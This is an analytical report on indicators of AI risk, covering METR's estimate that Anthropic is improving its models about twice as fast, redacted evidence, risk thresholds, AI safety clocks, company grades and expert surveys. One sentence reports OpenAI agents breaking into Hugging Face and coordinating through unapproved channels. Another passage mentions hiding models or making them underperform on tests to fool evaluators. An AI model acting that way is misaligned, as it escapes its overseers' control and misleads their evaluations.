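Raising the share of AI research done by AI from 26 to 50 percent adds little speed, but raising it from 95 to 100 percent removes the limit on speed altogether. The share could therefore rise for a long time with only a modest effect before a small further increase has a large effect. This is a reason to track the share early and to avoid treating it as a measure of speed.

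The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that as Claude wrote more code at Anthropic, human review time became the constraint. Code is also a poor measure of research, because AI makes it easy to produce code that nobody would have bothered to write by hand. For this reason, Redwood Research guessed in 2025 that even if AI wrote 90 percent of the code, engineers would be less than twice as productive.

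In July, METR (2026) estimated how much total output rises when researchers produce more code. If researchers used to spend half their time coding and now produce eight times as much code, a standard economic formula implies that their total output is 8^0.5, or 2.83, times what it was. The calculation assumes that a line of code is worth as much as before, which Redwood disputes. An earlier METR (2026) survey found a similar gap, with respondents estimating that AI made them about three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. One possible reason is that people now do tasks that AI handles quickly but that weren't important enough to do before.

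The share of research done by AI is also hard to interpret because companies do different work once they have AI, as a commenter on Redwood Research's blog objected. If a team that used to run ten experiments a month now runs a hundred, with agents running ninety of them, AI does 90 percent of the work. But if the extra experiments are mostly minor variations, the team may learn only a little more than before.

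AI research also depends on computing time, which doesn't increase when staff become more productive. Estimates of how much this limits progress vary widely. Anthropic reported that its Mythos model made staff about four times as productive, and estimated that AI would have to help roughly ten times as much as that to double overall progress. Redwood Research disputes this in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, and guesses that making researchers five times as fast would be enough. It also estimates that another group's forecasting model implies a figure of about eight. If Redwood is right, a fourfold gain in productivity comes close to doubling the pace of AI progress.

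### METR's estimate from inside Anthropic

METR avoided part of this problem by also measuring how fast the models improve. Its team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the team interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment but used Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyze data. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

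The published estimate uses scores on Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. Since October 2025 the scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (95 percent interval, 1.5 to 2.8). The earlier rate was already high, since it covers the period after the general speed-up that Epoch AI dated to April 2024.

Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was only 1.4. METR said the difference might arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Overall, most of the METR staff involved thought that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, but METR said it wouldn't be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3.

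Outsiders could not have made the same estimate from published models. Mowshowitz points out that those models alone could instead reflect a single jump with Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged pace. An earlier Anthropic estimate was about 1.7, and adding recent internal models raised it to 1.9.

METR was confident that the acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute, so a public series on compute would have given little warning of it. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered more in late 2025. On the simplest reading, if the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI accounted for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase, and without that contribution Anthropic would still have progressed about 1.2 times as fast as before.

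This happened even though AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without human help. Researchers described "signs of life" suggesting that it might soon. According to Lorica, METR also found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

The estimate's main weakness is that it uses benchmarks, which mostly contain tasks with clear answers and are increasingly saturated. METR considers the link between benchmark performance and broader real-world ability uncertain, but news reports tended to omit this caveat. The summary of Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) says the company is developing its AI systems "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago". This claim is simple enough for a headline indicator, but it covers much more than METR measured.

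### What Anthropic redacted

The public can't check METR's reasoning, because Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Bot Mutiny lists what METR saw but could not describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress, details of bottlenecks, and forecasts. METR could disclose that material had been redacted and whether its conclusions depended on it. METR acknowledged that readers must take more of its conclusions on trust than is ideal.

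Anthropic explained that the missing information could help other companies speed up their own research. This is a real difficulty that climate scientists don't face, since publishing a CO2 reading doesn't add CO2 to the air. But a company would also have commercial reasons to keep this information from competitors, and outsiders can't tell which motive led to a redaction. METR found that even the full evidence was often open to several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to put it together.

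METR had planned a check relevant to Anthropic's third measure, on how the company divides its compute between capabilities and safety, but Anthropic dropped it midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. The 6 percent figure from September therefore remains the company's own.

### A threshold close to the estimate

Anthropic's safety policy includes an early warning threshold for a dramatic acceleration of AI research, and the company has publicly used a doubling of the pace as its yardstick. Its first assessment of this kind of risk in 2026, published in February, relied partly on a staff survey. In May, METR (2026) judged the report's evidence inadequate because the survey was small, its questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. The report also failed to account for the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research long before fully automating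 it. METR still agreed that the risk from the models at the time was very low, but based that conclusion on other evidence.

The public version of Anthropic's August report described a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, compares this with the private version that METR read, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true factor could plausibly be above two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

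In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on November 5, 2026, METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's mid-July models were low, but considers it plausible that Anthropic had crossed its early warning threshold by then. METR's Ajeya Cotra, whom Mowshowitz quotes, went further and wrote that Anthropic appeared to have crossed it already.

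This is a problem even if nobody acted in bad faith. An indicator with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8 can't show whether the true value is above or below 2, so a company can largely decide for itself when it has crossed the line. "Not yet by a factor of 2" and "roughly two" were both defensible descriptions of the same estimate, but only the first suggests that nothing needs to happen yet. A better rule would take effect when the upper part of the interval passes the threshold, or when outside evaluators think the company has plausibly crossed it. This would cause more false alarms, but a company that waits until it is certain may have little time left to respond.

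### Embedded evaluators as auditors

Companies also publish different kinds of information. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported that the company had reached its goal of building an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to build an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Its researchers write code faster and run more experiments than before, but the company warned that overall progress probably won't speed up as much because research has many potential bottlenecks. None of this can be compared with Anthropic's 26 percent, so a reader can't tell which company has automated more of its research.

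Anthropic acknowledges that comparisons would require common methods and independent checks, and it wants evaluators from several organizations to monitor its three measures. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and Accenture. It says evaluators shouldn't own shares in a company they evaluate or depend on it financially. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the six METR employees have company equipment and workspace. It also cites a warning from Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, that repeatable tests and the evaluators' expertise matter as well as access.

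A public series would need repeatable tests. METR's assessment was a one-off study, with methods its staff chose as they learned what data existed. An auditor would instead apply the same definitions to every company at regular intervals. METR's first Frontier Risk Report is a partial precedent. METR says it gained access for that report to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to information about how the companies used them.

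The staffing would be manageable. Two and a half people working for eleven weeks is about 27 person-weeks. Doing this twice a year at four companies would take about 220 person-weeks, or roughly five full-time staff. Getting every company to agree to the same terms would be much harder, as would finding enough independent people with the necessary skills. While METR was assessing Anthropic, one member of its team discussed a job with the company and received an offer. The person declined it, and METR disclosed this and had a colleague review the work. METR also acknowledged that criticizing redactions could lose it access to companies in the future.

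An auditor that companies can exclude is in a weak position, so access would have to come from a law or a binding agreement. The law or agreement could also list a few figures that a company may never redact, such as the estimated speed-up with its margin of error, the share of research at each automation level, and the share of compute that goes to safety. Anthropic let METR publish its highest-level conclusions freely, which suggests that companies could accept such a rule without revealing their methods.

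Auditors would be most needed if a law or a pacing agreement used these figures to limit companies. That could happen if others take up Kaplan's proposal to include AI's effect on research among the measures for pacing. A company near a limit on AI-led research could have an employee approve one step of each task and report the work as collaboration. The published share of AI-led research would then fall, though the research would go just as fast. Faster progress is harder to disguise, because a company would have to hide its best models or make them perform badly on tests, and evaluators who work with those models every day have a fair chance of noticing.

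## Clocks, report cards and dashboards: indicators built on judgment

Readers of compute totals, test scores and incident counts have to judge for themselves how much danger the figures imply. Several organizations have experts make that judgment, then publish it as a time on a clock, a grade or a probability.

### Two clocks

The best-known example is the Doomsday Clock, on which midnight stands for global catastrophe. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a magazine founded in 1945 by Albert Einstein, Robert Oppenheimer and University of Chicago scientists, introduced the clock in 1947, set at seven minutes to midnight. A board of specialists in nuclear risk, climate change and new technologies sets the time each year after consulting a second board that includes eight Nobel laureates. On January 27, 2026, the first board moved the clock from 89 to 85 seconds to midnight, the closest yet.

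The board sets the clock without a formula. It explains its choice in an essay, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026). Most of the essay is about nuclear weapons, climate change and biological threats. The passages on AI cover its military use, its potential to help design new pathogens, disinformation, and President Trump's decision to revoke an order on AI safety. Because the clock gives a single time for all these threats, nobody can tell how much of the four-second move was due to AI.

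IMD, a business school in Switzerland, borrowed the format in September 2024 for a clock about AI alone. Midnight on its AI Safety Clock is the point at which AI systems that act without human oversight could become dangerous for humanity. According to IMD's *AI Safety Clock*, researchers follow more than 1,000 websites and 3,470 news feeds, add expert opinions, and judge how well AI reasons, how independently it acts and how much it can do in the physical world. They also consider regulation and companies' own safety policies. IMD doesn't give a rule for turning all this into minutes to midnight.

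| Setting | Minutes to midnight | Change |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 29 | First setting |
| December 2024 | 26 | 3 minutes closer |
| February 2025 | 24 | 2 minutes closer |
| September 2025 | 20 | 4 minutes closer |
| March 2026 | 18 | 2 minutes closer |

The clock still stood at 18 minutes in early September 2026. IMD (2025) attributed the four-minute jump to a new phase in how companies develop and deploy AI. IMD (2026) attributed the latest move to stronger language models, the spread of AI agents in ordinary businesses, and military use.

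### Whether a clock can be wrong

Other stations can expose a false CO2 reading, but no observation could show that a clock should read 25 minutes to midnight instead of 18, because nobody has defined what a minute stands for. The Doomsday Clock stayed at seven minutes throughout the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Taken literally, its current setting means the world is five times closer to catastrophe now than it was then. The Bulletin has also added climate change and other threats since 1947, so old and new settings don't cover the same threats.

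Readers can at least check whether a clock's makers follow their own reasoning. In March 2026 IMD named several developments that could prompt the clock's next move, including AI models that coordinate with other AI systems. In July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, and a month later it disclosed that they had coordinated through unapproved channels. IMD had not moved the clock by early September. It may have been waiting for its next regular review, but readers can't tell whether IMD thought the incident unimportant or hadn't yet considered it.

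A publisher could also estimate a clock's margin of error by giving the same evidence to several separate panels. If one panel chose 12 minutes and another 30, a two-minute move would mean very little.

A clock is also less informative if it moves mostly in one direction. The Bulletin has reset its clock 27 times and turned it back eight times, according to ITWeb. The clock was furthest from midnight in 1991, at 17 minutes, so it did reflect the end of the Cold War. IMD has moved its clock four times, always forward. Its researchers say effective regulation could turn the clock back, but they moved it forward again in March 2026 even though the EU had begun to enforce parts of its AI Act. If everyone expects the next move to be forward, they learn little when it happens and would learn much more from a reversal.

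A clock that only moves forward also runs out of minutes. IMD's clock moved 11 minutes closer to midnight in its first 18 months, and at that pace it would get there around the end of August 2028. IMD doesn't claim to predict when midnight will come, so at some point its clock will have to stop, turn back or take smaller steps. The Bulletin has already taken smaller steps, switching in recent years from counting minutes to seconds, according to Associated Press' *'Doomsday Clock' moves closer to midnight* (2026).

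IMD defends the clock as a means of communication. It says the clock is meant to "raise awareness, not alarm", and that the numbers highlight trends and start discussions. By that standard, the clock succeeds if people who see it understand the danger better or act on it. IMD says the Doomsday Clock has raised awareness of nuclear risks but cites no evidence.

Research on frightening messages gives some indirect support for using a clock. In 2015 the psychologist Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues pooled the results of 127 papers on such messages, many about health. The messages generally changed attitudes, intentions and behavior, and they worked better when they also told people what they could do about the danger. This suggests that a clock would work better with clear advice. But getting someone to book a medical test is much easier than getting voters to press for AI rules, and people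 may stop paying attention to a warning repeated every few months.

### Grades for companies

A grade for a company is easier to act on than a time on a clock, because it shows which company could do better. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes such grades in its AI Safety Index. *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) states that the aim is to create "reputational pressure to meet higher standards".

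The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the fourth edition, covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Institute staff collected public documents, news reports and benchmark results up to June 3, and sent the companies a questionnaire, which five answered. Seven outside experts then graded the domains they knew best and decided individually how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades within each domain, on a scale from 0 for an F to 4.3 for an A+, then averaged the six domain scores.

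| Company | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.64 (C+) | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) |
| OpenAI | 2.10 (C) | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 (C-) | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) |
| Meta | 1.06 (D) | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 0.62 (F) | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D-) |
| Alibaba Cloud | Not graded | 0.98 (D-) | 0.87 (D-) |
| xAI | 1.23 (D) | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) |
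| DeepSeek | 0.37 (F) | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) |
| Mistral | Not graded | Not graded | 0.33 (F) |

The scores for summer 2025 come from Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025). Some of the changes since then have clear explanations. xAI did not return the questionnaire in 2026, and the graders criticized it because people had used its Grok model to make sexual images of real people, including minors. OpenAI's drop from C+ to C means much less, since its score fell by only 0.03, and the 2026 report lists its grade as C+ in the text but C in the scorecard.

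DeepSeek's score rose by 0.65 points in half a year, then fell by 0.55. The company may have changed, but the panel also changed, as only six of the winter edition's eight graders returned. Suppose two of eight graders give a company 2.0 points and the other six average 0.67. The overall average is 1.0, a D. If the two generous graders leave, it drops to 0.67, an F, although the company has done nothing different. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't check for this effect. It could publish a second set of averages using only the experts who graded both editions.

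The average can also hide a serious weakness. Anthropic's 2026 average gave equal weight to a B+ for information sharing and a D+ for existential safety, which covers its plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.

A company's grade can rise even when it has weakened its safety commitments. The 2026 graders objected that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped commitments to pause development if danger approached. One wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Yet Anthropic's grade for its safety framework rose from C+ to B-, partly because graders found the document more detailed than any other company's.

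### Rating the safety plans line by line

A stricter scoring method makes it easier to see where a grade comes from. In December 2025 the nonprofit SaferAI published ratings of twelve companies' safety frameworks, the documents that say how they will manage catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It gives a score, quotations and reasons for each of the 780 combinations of company and criterion, so companies and outsiders can dispute individual scores.

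Scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would score 54 percent.

| Dimension | Median | Score from copying the best peers |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analyzing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Governing risks | 20% | 75% |

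The four figures in the last column average 54 percent, which suggests that the dimensions have equal weight. The gap is largest for governance, where companies could adopt arrangements that others already have. For example, seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audits.

The same month, the Future of Life Institute's panel gave Anthropic's framework a C+, which sounds far better than 34 percent. Anthropic is ahead in both ratings, but the ratings aren't fully independent, because the institute bases its questions about frameworks on SaferAI's.

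SaferAI rates companies' written commitments, which they may not keep. A company can raise its score by making more specific commitments, but California can fine a large developer for violating its own framework. A cautious lawyer might therefore prefer the vague phrases that Stelling and colleagues criticize, such as "may consider".

Neither rating measures total risk, which can rise while every company behaves better. Suppose better safeguards halve the chance that a new model causes a disaster, from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. If companies release ten of these models instead of two, the chance of at least one disaster rises from about 2 percent to about 5 percent. Total risk also depends on developers that nobody has graded.

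Tests of the models themselves cover some of what company ratings miss. The Systemic Risk Index grades models on their responses to harmful requests, and a newer public tracker assesses how they behave as autonomous agents. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports large differences between models on that tracker, with downloadable ones doing worst.

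### Asking experts for a probability

A probability of catastrophe would be the most direct indicator of AI risk, and researchers have repeatedly asked experts to estimate it. The longest series of estimates comes from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Katja Grace led in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. The paper on the first survey was the 16th most discussed in the world in 2017, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*.

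In one question, AI researchers assume that machines will eventually match human abilities and divide 100 percent among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median for the worst outcome was 5 percent in both 2022 and 2023, according to the Manifold prediction market page *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI*.

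The wording of a question can strongly affect the answers. In 2023 Grace's team also asked groups of researchers different versions of a question about human extinction or permanent loss of power. The median estimate was 5 percent when the question was about AI advances in general, and 10 percent when it was only about people failing to control AI. Failing to control AI is just one way AI advances could lead to that outcome, so the second probability can't be higher than the first.

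GLOBAÏA's *Faster Than Oversight*, a website of AI indicators, reported in October 2026 that the median had doubled from 5 to 10 percent between the 2023 and 2024 surveys. Switching between those two versions of the question would have produced the same doubling in 2023 without any change of opinion, so the rise may or may not mean that researchers became more worried.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer project that collects monthly forecasts from the same 339 experts in industry, academia and policy. In 2026 the panel's median forecast was a 5 percent chance that AI will kill more than a tenth of humanity by 2100. Assuming rapid AI progress by 2030, the median was 10 percent, compared with 15 percent for a catastrophe of that size from any cause, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

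These researchers had to correct an early report. Comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* explain that they had asked what the panelists would think in the future, then presented the answers as the probability of the events themselves. The series is also still short. The panel first updated an earlier forecast in its eighth round, in June 2026.

Other surveys use "catastrophe" for much smaller events. In a study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, it could mean a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, an amount a single large hurricane can cause. The study's 272 experts judged 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk more than 10 percent likely to become catastrophic, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. A headline could compare this with the monthly panel's 5 percent, even though the panel's threshold for deaths is about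 800 times higher.

The choice of experts also affects the estimate. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent. The median among "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events, was 0.38 percent. Nobody can yet say which group was right, but organizers can check how well the same people predict events over a year or two. Accuracy on those questions is weak evidence of accuracy about extinction, but publishing each group's record beside its estimate would give readers some reason to trust one group over another.

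In September 2026 a single person's estimate drew far more attention than these surveys usually get. Jacob Coxon, who had just resigned from Anthropic, wrote that people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, put the chance at more than 10 percent within ten years. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reported that these statements "shook the world". Tang (2026), in *There is still time to reset the AI Doomsday Clock*, notes that AI researchers had made such claims before, and thinks these spread because safety researchers inside the labs confirmed them. If so, an estimate may attract attention more for the reputation of the people behind it than for the number itself.

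### Eight numbers on one page

A dashboard shows several indicators side by side without combining them. GLOBAÏA's website opens with eight, and each leads to charts and sources. In October 2026 they were:

| Figure | What it describes |
|---|---|
| 57 → 88% | Scores on benchmarks |
| About 17 hours | METR's time horizon for the best model |
| 5 companies | Control of most computing power, talent and money for frontier AI |
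| $388 million | Cost of training one model |
| 200–1,200 to 1 | Spending on capability compared with safety |
| More than 14,000 | Incidents in the OECD's monitor |
| 23 → 0 | Principles from a 2017 pledge by AI researchers that are still "kept" |
| 5% → 10% | Median researcher's estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent loss of power |

A reader learns more from this page than from a clock because it shows capability, money, harm and opinion separately. Someone who distrusts the surveys can ignore them and still use the rest. GLOBAÏA also names its sources and warns that the probability of doom is "informal shorthand, not a rigorous measure".

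But a dashboard has the faults of every measure on it. The 17-hour figure dates from April and lies in the range that METR considers unreliable. The incident count was well below the nearly 19,000 that the OECD's monitor listed in November. By December, GLOBAÏA had changed the spending ratio to between 700 and 1,400 to 1. The lower end had more than tripled in two months, probably because GLOBAÏA changed what it counted. The caption under "23 → 0" says only that most of the principles conflict with current practice, not that none are kept.

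Some of the figures also can't improve, even if safety does. A running total of incidents never falls, and neither does the record cost of training a model.

Eight numbers are also too many for a headline. If GLOBAÏA doesn't choose which figure should lead, journalists will, as they often do with temperature in climate news. The most dramatic figures, such as the spending ratio and the broken principles, are among the least well defined.

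Journalists don't always need a single figure, however. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported on the Future of Life Institute's index, but its headline was about the broken commitments, and the grades appeared further down. The graders' written findings showed what had changed, whereas Anthropic's overall score had moved by only a hundredth of a point.
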